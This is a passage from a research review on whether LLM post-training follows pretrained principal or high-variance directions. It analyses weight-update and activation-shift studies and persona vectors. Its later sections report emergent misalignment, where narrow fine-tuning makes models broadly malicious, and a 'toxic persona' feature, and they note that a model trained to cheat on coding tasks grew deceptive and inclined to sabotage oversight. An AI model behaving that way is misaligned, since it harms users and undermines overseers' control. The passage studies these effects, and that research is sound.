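The model improved even when training could not change its leading directions, so they aren't necessary for the gain. It got worse when training could change only those directions. But restricting training to a random subspace also eliminated the gain, which suggests that the subspace's size matters as well as its location. The difference in score between the random subspace and the leading directions is therefore the better estimate of the harm. It is 3.9 percentage points, or about two of the 50 test problems.

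Across two models and three kinds of task, GCPO beat LoRA of the same rank by 1.2 to 4.0 points. The consistent gain is encouraging, but the three runs in each setting used the same small test sets, with 17 problems for code and 68 for tools. Protecting more than eight directions lowered accuracy in Qwen3 8B, although even 64 directions make up less than 2 per cent of the model's width. Some of the useful update may therefore lie in directions just below the top eight.

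Most of the protection of other abilities came from LoRA rather than from avoiding the principal directions. After mathematics training with unrestricted GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, GLM4 9B's accuracy with tools fell by 15 points. It rose by 0.7 points with LoRA and by 0.9 points with GCPO. The unrestricted GRPO runs also used ten times the learning rate of the other full-parameter methods, which may explain much of their instability.

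### Protecting principal directions during SFT

The method in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) discourages changes to principal directions without forbidding them. It adds the penalty

λ‖UₖᵀΔWVₖ‖²

to the SFT loss, where Uₖ and Vₖ contain the k leading output and input singular vectors of a pretrained matrix. The penalty therefore applies to changes in how the leading inputs connect to the leading outputs. With k set to 768, the researchers trained three models on mathematics and also tested them on instruction following, general knowledge, safety and other subjects.

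| Model | Mathematics: before | SFT | SFT with penalty | Other tests: before | SFT | SFT with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6 | 25.7 | 26.0 | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.5 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.7 | 25.7 | 26.9 | 47.3 | 41.1 | 42.8 |

The penalty slightly improved every average. On the other tests, it recovered about half of what Qwen2.5 7B had lost through SFT, and about a quarter of what the 3B model had lost. Most of the forgetting in the smaller model therefore had other causes, or the penalty was too weak to prevent it. The advantage persisted after the same further training with reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5 7B averaging 45.6 on mathematics if SFT had included the penalty and 43.2 if it had not.

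Extending the penalty to all directions made the models learn less, so the benefit doesn't come just from restraining every weight. The experiment would be more conclusive if it also tested a penalty on an equally large block of minor or random directions. The penalty mainly restrains mixing and rescaling within the protected block. Despite the method's name, it doesn't directly prevent the protected subspace from rotating as a whole, because it doesn't restrict changes that connect directions inside the block to directions outside it. The measured rotation of the leading directions did fall, however.

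*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* also provides some evidence about what fine-tuning does by default. In the first attention layer, a block of leading directions made up 5 per cent of the possible connections but held about 20 per cent of the squared size of the gradients. That is about four times the share an even spread would give, though most of the squared size still lay outside the block.

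### Removing parts of a finished update

Qi and colleagues split training updates into diagonal, off-diagonal and outside parts, then added different combinations back to the base model to test which parts a trained model needs. They examined 25 stages of training that had raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by at least one point. Without the diagonal part, which rescales existing connections, 24 of the 25 models scored within 4.3 points of the fully trained model.

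This result is less impressive than it sounds, because in all but two of the training chains the diagonal held at most about 1 per cent of the squared size of the update, so removing it hardly changed the model. The other two chains gave opposite results. In Qwen3 8B, removing the diagonal lowered the score by 4.3 points, whereas a random removal of the same size lowered it by 15.2. In the small Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1, removing the diagonal lowered the score by 20.3 points, more than a random removal did. That model began to loop, reconsidering without reaching an answer, and the average number of times it wrote "Wait" rose from 46 to 172 per response.

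In many of the models trained with reinforcement learning, keeping only the off-diagonal part of the update worked almost as well as keeping both that part and the part outside the pretrained singular directions. Keeping only the outside part also worked almost as well as keeping both. Since either part was sufficient, neither was necessary, and showing that one part of an update is sufficient doesn't show that the gain is located only there. SFT models varied more, and in some of them one part alone scored higher than the two together.

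The diagonal also differs from the leading directions because it includes the weakest singular values as well as the strongest. Bao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, removed the SFT update along the leading directions more specifically. For each matrix, they found the leading input directions that together account for half the sum of the squared singular values, restored the matrix's original response to those directions, and kept the SFT update for the rest. This requires no data or further training.

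In Qwen3-14B-Base, SFT raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 25.9 to 56.7. Removing the principal part of the update raised it further, to 59.1, and improved the average on six other benchmarks by 1.5 points. In Qwen2.5 7B, the same procedure added 2.9 points on mathematics and 2.3 on the others. SFT's changes to the leading input directions were therefore unnecessary for the gain and slightly harmful.

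The procedure also makes the update smaller, which might help by itself. Averaging the weights before and after SFT provides a comparison, because it shrinks the update equally in every direction. In Qwen2.5 7B, averaging improved the other benchmarks by 2.2 points, nearly as much as removing the principal part, but it improved mathematics by only 0.8 points. In the 14B model, it lowered the average scores on both mathematics and the other benchmarks. A smaller update can account for much of the 7B model's improvement outside mathematics, but not for the rest of the improvement.

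### Reusing the pretrained singular vectors

Yu and colleagues replaced the leading singular vectors of fine-tuned models with other vectors while keeping the fine-tuned singular values. In BERT models trained to judge pairs of sentences, performance barely changed when they restored the pretrained vectors or used the 30 leading vectors from a model trained on a different task. Performance dropped substantially when they used random vectors or zeros.

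The swaps show that the small rotations from fine-tuning weren't needed, but this is partly because the replacement vectors were nearly identical to the ones they replaced. The random control shows that the leading directions matter to the trained model, but it exaggerates the effect of losing any one of them, because a random vector usually isn't perpendicular to the remaining singular vectors and so disturbs those too. A separate test avoided this problem by deleting components. Removing the leading ones lowered performance immediately, whereas removing up to 90 per cent of the components, starting with the smallest, had a negligible effect.

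To test whether the pretrained directions are enough to learn a new task, Yu and colleagues froze all the singular vectors in DeBERTa. For each matrix in the last two blocks of layers, they trained only a 300 by 300 table of numbers that could rescale and mix the 300 leading directions. The model averaged 86.7 on the eight sentence-level tasks, compared with 88.3 when they trained every weight. The leading directions were thus enough for most of the performance, with 0.2 per cent as many trainable parameters.

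However, the leading directions weren't the only ones that worked. A comparison of leading, middle and trailing directions found only modest differences between them, and the number of directions and the choice of layers mattered more. An even smaller method, which trains only the constants added to each layer's output, averaged 86.2. These tasks seem to require so little change that many restricted forms of training work, so good results within the leading directions are weak evidence of which directions unrestricted training would follow.

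### A single direction of the update

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a test that keeps only the strongest singular component of a reinforcement learning update. The component must then be scaled up to the size of the whole update, which makes it five times as large if it holds 4 per cent of the update's squared size. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* that adding this enlarged component to the base model gives almost the same reasoning performance as the full update.

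This shows that a single direction per matrix can be enough, but not that training follows the pretrained model's principal directions. The single direction is the strongest one in the update, and it may not have been prominent in the pretrained matrix.

Ye and colleagues applied the same idea during training. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on a game of combining numbers to reach a target, and every ten steps they replaced the accumulated update with its strongest component. Accuracy on new problems was only slightly lower than with ordinary training, although rewards on the training problems were much lower. They infer that the rest of the update mostly fits the training problems. They also argue that they should expect a strong single component because the gradient for each token has only one component. This doesn't explain the result, because a sum of many such gradients can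 have as many components as the matrix allows.

Ye and colleagues found that keeping only the strongest component of the finished update lowered scores outside mathematics. They tested four models trained only with reinforcement learning on instruction following, knowledge and safety, and 15 of the 16 scores fell, by 2.6 to 7.2 points. They conclude that the discarded components preserve the model's other abilities.

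The enlarged component itself probably did the damage, and the rest of the update either offset it or was harmless. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the apparent starting point for one of the four models, scored 78.3 on safety without any update, compared with 77.4 for the model with the full update and 73.2 for the one with only the enlarged component. If missing components were the whole problem, the model with no update should have scored lowest. If the enlarged component did cause the damage, the same direction was both sufficient for the gain in reasoning and harmful to other abilities at that size.

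## Shifts in activations during post-training

A weight update can avoid the principal directions of a matrix and still move the layer's output along its high-variance directions, so the experiments on weights don't settle the hypothesis for activations. Settling it requires comparing the activation shift with the spread of the base model's activations. We found no study that made this comparison for SFT, DPO or RLHF. Several came close, but most measured the distance activations moved and not the direction.

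### The direct test

The test uses a fixed set of inputs, one layer and one token position, such as the last token of each prompt. The researcher computes the covariance matrix C of the base model's activations on these inputs, then the activation shift that post-training causes for each input.

These shifts have an average, m, and they vary around it. The overlap of the average shift with the k leading eigenvectors of C, u₁ to uₖ, is the share

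Σ (uᵢ · m)² / ‖m‖².

To analyze how the shifts vary, the researcher subtracts m from each one, finds the principal components of the results, and calculates the same share for each component.

Both results need to be compared with two baselines. The first is a random direction in n dimensions, where the k leading eigenvectors account for k/n of the squared length on average. The second is a covariance-matched direction, drawn from a normal distribution with covariance C, as in genetic drift. Over many draws of the second kind, the leading eigenvectors account for the same share of the total squared length as of the base model's variance.

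Suppose that activations have three uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 16, 3 and 1, and that post-training shifts them by (2, 2, 3) on one prompt and (2, 2, −1) on another. The average shift is (2, 2, 1).

| Direction | Share along the highest-variance axis |
|---|---|
| Random | 33% |
| Covariance-matched | 80% |
| Average shift | 44% |
| Leading component of the remaining variation | 0% |

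The average shift leans towards the highest-variance axis, but much less than noise with the base model's covariance would. The two shifts differ only along the lowest-variance axis, so all the variation around the average lies there. In this case, the average accounts for most of the shifts' mean squared length (9 of 13, or 69 per cent).

### How far activations move

The closest published statistic is the "PCA shift", which *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) used to compare SFT with reinforcement learning. It measures how far a layer's average activation has moved from the base model's along the first two principal components of the layer's activations. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) gives a formula for it. Models trained with reinforcement learning had smaller PCA shifts than SFT models on mathematics, other reasoning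 tasks and tasks that need no reasoning.

A small PCA shift can mean that the activations moved mostly outside the two leading components or that they hardly moved. In the three-coordinate example, a shift of (1, 0, 0) lies within the plane of the two leading components and has a PCA shift of 1. A shift of (2, 0, 6) has a PCA shift of 2, although only 10 per cent of its squared length lies in that plane. Reinforcement learning usually makes much smaller weight updates than SFT, so it would probably have the smaller PCA shift whatever direction the activations moved. The formula also seems to use components fitted separately for each model, in which case it compares positions on different axes. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports the distance between average activations before and after training, which also measures the size of the shift but not its direction.

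Other researchers describe the change with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a dictionary's features through 13 checkpoints of a run with the GRPO algorithm. Most of the change occurred in about ten features. The largest change in any feature's average activation rose from 0.013 in layer 6 to 0.060 in layer 27, but part of that rise may be because activations usually grow with depth.

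*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used a related kind of dictionary and found that SFT introduced many features almost unique to the SFT model and suppressed others, whereas reinforcement learning kept most of the base model's features. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) likewise found that SFT made the internal representations of some concepts harder to separate, while RLVR preserved them. These results agree with the weight measurements, which also show that SFT changes a model more than reinforcement learning does. They don't show whether those changes follow the pretrained model's high-variance directions, because a dictionary feature can lie along a direction of high or low variance.

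*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* found cosine similarities above 0.96 between activations before and after SFT. It also fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, subtracted the average shift in activations and applied singular value decomposition to the rest. In layer 7, one component held 68 to 89 per cent of the remaining variance, depending on the task. In layer 22, the largest component the study singled out held 17 to 33 per cent. The shifts therefore differed from token to token mainly along one direction in layer 7, and along more directions in layer 22.

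The study compared these components with dictionary features, not with the eigenvectors of the original activations, so the activations could have had high or low variance along the line before training. The starting model was already an instruction-tuned Gemma, so the shifts come from a second round of post-training. Because the analysis pooled all token positions, a few tokens with very large activations could have produced much of the concentration in layer 7.

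### A shift that most inputs share

Much of the activation shift is the same for every input. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, fine-tuned 18 language models on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks. The average shift accounted for 83 per cent of the shifts' mean squared length with LoRA and 81 per cent with full fine-tuning. On nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language, it accounted for 71 per cent with LoRA.

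A constant shift was also enough to learn the tasks. Gröger and colleagues froze the models and trained one vector per layer, which they added to the activation at every token. Average accuracy rose from 62.0 to 74.6 per cent, compared with 74.5 per cent for LoRA.

However, almost any weight change would produce a shared shift. With a trained LoRA, the shift on a single input had an average cosine of 0.91 with the average shift, compared with 0.84 for a LoRA with random weights. This is probably because activations have a large mean. A weight change ΔW shifts a layer's output by ΔWx. If the inputs x have a mean of (10, 0) and a variance of 1 in each coordinate, about 98 per cent of the expected squared shift from a random ΔW comes from the mean and is therefore the same for every input.

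On the same tasks, the trained LoRA's average shift had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the separately trained constant vector, compared with 0.06 for the random LoRA. The two training methods thus shifted activations in similar directions for the same task. But a constant shift can point in any direction, so this doesn't show that the base model's activations varied much along that one.

A large average activation could also explain why training on a narrow topic affects unrelated text. An update affects a new input x′ more when x · x′ is large for the training inputs x, and if all activations share a large average, x · x′ is large for nearly every pair of inputs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) looked for such an effect in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and the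 original model on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text, then averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

They then translated the average shifts into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the list included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they added the shift to a model's activations as it answered unrelated questions, it wrote text similar to its training data. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed pretraining text into the training data. They warn that these models may be poor substitutes for models with ordinary chat training. The direction depended on what the model had learned, so the base model's variance can't determine it alone. But a base model's activations vary with topic, and a shift towards finance could lie along one of the larger axes of that variation.

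The shift is larger when the input concerns the trained behaviour. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word in a guessing game, 20 for each of four original models. They scaled every activation to the same length, then divided the squared shift by the original model's total variance across neutral prompts. The table shows the median ratios.

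| Original model | Prompts about the game | Neutral prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.300 | 0.088 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.263 | 0.097 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.516 | 0.101 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.720 | 0.177 | 4.1 |

Because the denominator sums the variance in all directions, equal values can describe very different shifts. With variances of 16, 3 and 1, a shift of 2.45 along any one axis gives a value of 0.3, even though it is about 0.6 standard deviations along the first axis and 2.45 along the third. Calculating the ratio separately for each eigenvector would come close to the direct test.

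### Where the shifts point

Some evidence suggests that post-training can move a model towards a state that the base model could already enter. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested how often models choose a wrong answer that the prompt suggests. On questions where a post-trained model had chosen the suggested answer, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B also chose it 22 per cent of the time. This rose to 69 per cent when eight turns of generic dialogue came before the question.

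Gupta and colleagues also calculated the activation shift between the base model and an SFT model trained from it, and added this shift to the base model's activations at a single layer. The altered model chose the suggested wrong answer on 87 per cent of test items, compared with 78 per cent for the SFT model. Adding a random direction did not have this effect. But without the suggestion, the altered model answered only 40 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 79 per cent for the SFT model. The dialogue and the SFT shift affected behaviour similarly, but that doesn't show that they move the activations in the same direction.

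Whether the direction that separates conversations from plain text counts as a high-variance direction depends on the inputs. Suppose that the two lie 6 units apart along it. This gap adds 9 to the variance in an even mixture, but only about 0.36 in a sample with one conversation in a hundred. The same shift could therefore follow a leading eigenvector in the first sample and a minor one in the second. Before looking at the shifts, the researcher should choose inputs that represent something definite, such as the pretraining text or the prompts that users send.

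In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on insecure code or risky financial advice. They computed the principal components of the models' activations on the training prompts before fine-tuning. They projected activations from other prompts onto these components, but did not project the shifts, which the direct test requires. Instead, they analyzed the shifts using a second set of components, computed from the shifts on the training prompts. The average training shift and 128 of these components reconstructed the shifts on other prompts with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9.

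The reconstruction worked better for prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning. At the last token, this overlap explained 84 per cent of the variation in the middle layer and 26 per cent in the final layer, compared with 3 to 4 per cent when random directions replaced the components. The result fits the prediction that an update affects new inputs according to how closely they resemble the training inputs. Projecting the shifts onto the earlier components would complete the test, although the starting models had already been post-trained.

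The theory also left open whether the error signals point along high-variance directions. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradients during language-model training are unusually large in a few directions derived from the activations, compared with the same number of control directions. This gives some reason to expect overlap, but a gradient describes only one step, and the study covers language-model training in general rather than post-training.

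The clearest counterexample is a trace of training order that fine-tuning left in low-variance directions. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B in sequence on six sets of facts about people with invented names. They then asked the model about the names and recorded its activations. A linear classifier trained on these activations distinguished names in the first set from those in the last with about 90 per cent accuracy.

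In a two-stage version of the experiment, the first principal component of the activations accounted for less than 7 per cent of the variance, and the first ten for less than 30 per cent. Names from the two stages overlapped completely along the first two components. In the six-stage version, the plane that captured most of the differences between the sets' averages accounted for only 1.13 per cent of the variance. A random plane in the model's 2,048 dimensions would account for about 0.1 per cent, so the trace was far from the leading directions but not in the directions with the least variance.

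This isn't quite a failure of the direct test, because the variance was measured in the fine-tuned model and the trace is a difference between inputs, not a shift from the base model. The trace pointed in roughly the same direction in four independent runs, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the direction existed before fine-tuning. If they are right, fine-tuning used a direction that pretraining had supplied, as the elicitation theory predicts, but had not given high variance.

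### Changes in the shape of the covariance

Post-training also changes how activations spread out. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured this in the post-training stages of Tülu 3.1 8B. They recorded the final layer's activation at the last token of each text and described the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix in two ways. One is the effective rank,

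exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of variance along the ith eigenvector. It is close to 1 if a single direction holds nearly all the variance, and equals the number of dimensions if the variance is even. The other is the rate of decay α, which assumes that the ith eigenvalue is proportional to i^−α. SFT and DPO spread the variance over more directions, and RLVR concentrated it in fewer.

RLVR's effect is not clear support for the hypothesis, because neither measure depends on the average activation or the directions of the eigenvectors. Suppose the variances along three axes are 16, 3 and 1, which gives an effective rank of 1.85. Adding (0, 0, 10) to every activation shifts them all far along the lowest-variance axis but leaves the effective rank unchanged. A rise to 2.36 could come from raising the third variance from 1 to 5 or from lowering the first from 16 to 7, so the increase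 doesn't show which axis changed.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that useful changes needn't involve the leading directions. They removed the ten leading eigenvectors, the directions with the most variance, from the activations of six pretrained models answering science questions, and accuracy changed by only about one percentage point. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell from 84–97 per cent to 16–23 per cent, slightly worse than guessing among four answers. Most of what the models needed for these questions therefore lay outside those directions.

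### Outliers, centring and scale

In many models, a single direction holds nearly all the variance in activations, for reasons that have little to do with the meaning of the text. Early layers write extremely large values into a few coordinates at certain tokens, often the first, and attention heads in later layers then attend heavily to those tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component held between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Leaving out the first token reduced this share from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen2.5 7B the component still held 99.7 per cent.

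In a model like this Qwen, the result of the direct test would depend almost entirely on the outlier. If one coordinate has a value of 1,000 and post-training raises it by 1 per cent, it shifts by 10, which could exceed the shift in all the others combined. The average shift would then overlap almost perfectly with the highest-variance direction, even if nothing else had changed. If the outlier stayed the same, the overlap would be close to zero, even if the shift closely followed the remaining high-variance directions.

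Outliers also inflate the cosine between activations before and after training. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999, but without the first coordinate they are perpendicular. This may explain some of the high cosines in the Gemma study.

Centring the activations, which means subtracting their average, can change the leading direction. A covariance matrix is centred, so it measures spread around the average, but some analyses use an uncentred matrix. If the activations in the three-coordinate example average (0, 0, 10), the mean squared activation along the third axis is 101, and the axis with the least variance becomes the leading direction of the uncentred matrix. The uncentred matrix is the right choice for predicting how much a weight change affects a layer's output, because the weights multiply the whole activation. Testing the hypothesis requires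 the centred matrix, because the hypothesis is about variation.

Rescaling can change the answer too. If we divide each axis of the example by its standard deviation, the average shift of (2, 2, 1) becomes (0.5, 1.15, 1). The first axis then holds 10 per cent of the shift's squared length instead of 44 per cent, which is below the chance value of 33 per cent. Language models rescale activations before most layers use them, so the raw variance may not be what matters for the next layer. The choice of layer also matters. Delisle and Tan found that the first component in Pythia 1.4B held 96 per cent of the variance in the middle of the network but much less at the final layer.

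Small samples are also a problem. A hundred prompts can reveal at most 99 directions of variation in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and any part of a shift outside those directions will appear to lie in directions with no variance. A convincing test would therefore need thousands of varied inputs, with separate sets for estimating the covariance and measuring the shift, and results with and without the first token and the leading component.

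## Changes in behaviour and the persona directions of base models

A base model can continue text in many voices, and post-training makes it answer almost always in one. Most of the evidence suggests that this change uses directions the base model already had. There is much less evidence that these were also the directions of greatest variance, and it comes mainly from the role-play study by Lu and colleagues, who took nearly all their measurements in post-trained models.

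A direction can exist in a base model and still account for very little of the variance in its activations. Suppose malicious advisers wrote one in a thousand of the documents in a sample, and activations on their documents lie 10 units from the rest. A researcher could find this direction and steer the model with it, but the gap adds only 0.1 to the variance. If half the documents are formal and half informal, a gap of just 2 units between them adds 1. A model that turned malicious during fine-tuning would then be following a low-variance direction that already existed in the base model.

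### The assistant among 275 roles

Lu and colleagues computed their role vectors in the middle layers of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, using up to 1,200 answers per role to a shared set of questions. The roles differed mostly along a few directions. Of several hundred possible components, 4 explained 70 per cent of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

The first component runs from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. Roles' positions along it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The later components were less similar across models.

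The researchers located the default assistant by asking the same questions with no role, or with an instruction to answer normally, and projecting the average activation onto the ten leading components. On the first component, the assistant lay 3 per cent of the way in from one end of the range that the roles covered. On the other nine, it lay closer to the middle, between 27 and 50 per cent of the way in from the nearer end.

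The Assistant Axis is the default assistant's activation minus the average of all the full role-play vectors. In the middle layer, its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 in all three models, so at least half of its squared length lies along that component. A random direction would have almost none of its squared length there. A covariance-matched random direction would have, on average, a fraction equal to the first component's share of the variance. In Gemma that share is at least 17.5 per cent, because the first component is the largest of four that together cover 70 per cent.

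This result is the most direct support for the behaviour version, but the axis compares two ways of using a finished model, not a model before and after training. Post-training may also have enlarged the first component. Some role vectors come from partial role-play, in which the model still calls itself an AI, and these add variation in how assistant-like the answers are.

The first component was similar when Lu and colleagues used 240 character traits instead of roles. Traits typical of an assistant, such as "conscientious" and "calm", were again at one end, and traits such as "flippant" and "bitter" were at the other.

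A bigger concern is that role-play by a post-trained model may not resemble the characters in pretraining text. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the sparse features active when Gemma 3 4B answers as itself, plays a role or writes a story. A core of features associated with the assistant remained active in the roles but not in the story characters. The roles Lu and colleagues compared may therefore be partly variations on the assistant, and the characters a base model writes could differ from one another along other directions.

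### The same axis in base models

In Gemma, the first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with their counterparts in the base model. These correspond to angles of about 22, 30 and 34 degrees, within the range that separated the gmax vectors of different *Anolis* species. The angles are far smaller than would be expected by chance in a space of thousands of dimensions.

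But the base model was reading the post-trained model's answers, so the spread between roles came partly from that text. If the base model had written its own answers as ghosts and consultants, the roles might have been less distinct, or distinct in other ways. The comparison also doesn't show that the difference is among the largest in the base model's ordinary activations. Even in the post-trained models, persona space as a whole explained only a fifth to a third of the activation variance on chat responses.

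In another experiment, Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models' activations while the base models continued openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength. Steering towards the assistant end made the completions describe more therapists and consultants, use words such as "friendly" and "kind" more often, and describe fewer people with a religious purpose. The direction seems to have represented a helpful kind of human before post-training also linked it to being an AI.

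This is good evidence that the direction existed before post-training, but not that it had high variance. Steering measures how the later layers respond when activations are shifted along a direction, and they could also respond strongly to the malicious direction in the example above.

### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions for single traits. To build one for rudeness, a researcher instructs a model to be rude and then to be polite, has a judge model discard answers that don't follow the instruction, and subtracts the average activation of the polite answers from that of the rude ones. According to Lu and colleagues, the 2025 study found that post-training can push a model's character along such directions, often in unexpected ways. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the study also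 found that training on narrow data caused broad shifts in persona that could account for misconduct elsewhere.

Shifts along persona vectors are useful for monitoring a training run, but they are linked to changes in the trait partly because of how the vectors are defined. A model that has become ruder will usually have shifted along a direction defined as the difference between rude and polite answers, whether rudeness had high or low variance in the base model. To test whether post-training follows high-variance directions, researchers would need to compare many traits and check whether training changes the high-variance ones more than we would expect from its data and rewards alone.

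In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of four of these directions (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) in 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue the description. They could extract working vectors after 0.22 per cent of pretraining, although humour developed much more slowly than evil. Vectors from early checkpoints also strengthened the traits when added to the fully post-trained model.

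The earliest vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with their final pretraining versions, an angle of about 73 degrees. A vector can evidently steer a model while pointing well away from the model's later direction, so successful steering is weak evidence that a direction has stayed the same. The results also varied between models. In Apertus 8B, vectors for evil from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the post-trained version.

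Moskvoretskii and colleagues then compared the stages of post-training. SFT weakened the effect of steering only for impoliteness, DPO weakened it for evil and sycophancy, and RLVR added little. They conclude that pretraining sets a persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". But they measured how strongly each model reacts to the same steering, which doesn't show how far training moved the model along the vector. They also did not compare the variance along these vectors with the variance along other directions.

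Steering can also produce something like the correlated response in Lande's equation. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that pushing a model towards nervousness also made it more careless. The vectors for the two traits had a correlation of 0.60, and the side effect was 18 per cent as large as the main effect. In a population, a genetic correlation of 0.60 between traits of equal variance would give a side effect of 60 per cent. A prediction based on the vectors' correlation would therefore have been too high here, provided that the judge scored both traits on comparable scales.

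*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness depends on which character the model is playing. A trait covariance matrix measured on the default assistant might therefore not predict changes in a model that training has moved towards another character, just as a G matrix from one population may not apply to related populations.

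### Emergent misalignment as a correlated response

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Similarly, selecting mice only for longer tibias also makes them heavier. If people who sabotage code also tend to be malicious in other ways, training a model to write like them could make it malicious in those ways too.

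Side effects alone are weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the spillover bound leads us to expect some from nearly any fine-tuning. But the hypothesis also predicts that if one direction has most of the variance, training on quite different faults should produce similar misconduct. With the G matrix from the earlier two-trait example, selection on trait 1 alone gives a response of (1, 0.8) and selection on trait 2 alone gives (0.8, 1). The two gradients are perpendicular, but the responses are only 13 degrees apart.

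The persona-feature account fits this prediction. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused a similar amount of misconduct on 44 other prompts, and correct answers to the same questions caused none. A version of GPT-4o without safety training behaved much the same way, so the misconduct can't simply result from losing safety training.

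Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect on the reasoning model o3-mini, which sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. Because a reward contains much less information than a full example answer, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a representation of general misconduct that training could use. However, a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

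To find the representation, they trained a sparse autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They ranked its 2.1 million features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning on wrong advice, and steered the model with the top 1,000. Ten features strongly controlled misconduct. The most effective one, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o caused misconduct, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed misconduct.

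This is some of the strongest evidence that fine-tuning can change behaviour along a pre-existing direction, but it doesn't show that the direction had high variance. The researchers chose features by how much their activation rose and how well they steered the model. A feature that is rarely active on ordinary text would add little to the variance, however strongly it steered the model. Nine other features also had larger increases in activation than the toxic persona.

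Distance from the assistant's end of the first persona component also doesn't fully explain misconduct. Lu and colleagues had models play a role for one turn and then sent a harmful request. The further the first answer lay from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But models playing demons were more harmful than models playing angels, even though the two roles lay about equally far along the axis.

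### Predicting which questions go wrong

A model with emergent misalignment may answer one question maliciously and the next normally. If properties of the model before fine-tuning determine this pattern, we should be able to predict it in advance. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 320 questions about harmful topics and 1,414 everyday ones. They recorded the activations on each question before fine-tuning, computed their squared projections onto 150 random directions, and fitted a regression to predict the fine-tuned models' harmlessness scores from these values. The regression explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores on held-out questions. It worked with activations from either the pretrained model or the instruction-tuned model that fine-tuning started from.

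Part of this may reflect subject matter, because activations encode what a question is about and some subjects leave more room for harmful answers. The pretrained model's own harmlessness scores were a weaker predictor. Their correlation with the scores after fine-tuning averaged about 0.3, which accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation. We would expect a much closer match if fine-tuning merely returned the model to its pretrained behaviour. Zhang and colleagues also point out that different narrow datasets lead to harmful answers on different questions, which wouldn't happen if the starting model determined everything.

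Li and colleagues included the training data in their prediction. For each of 822 chat prompts, they measured the distance between its activation before fine-tuning and the average activation on the training prompts. The closer a prompt was to this average, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero.

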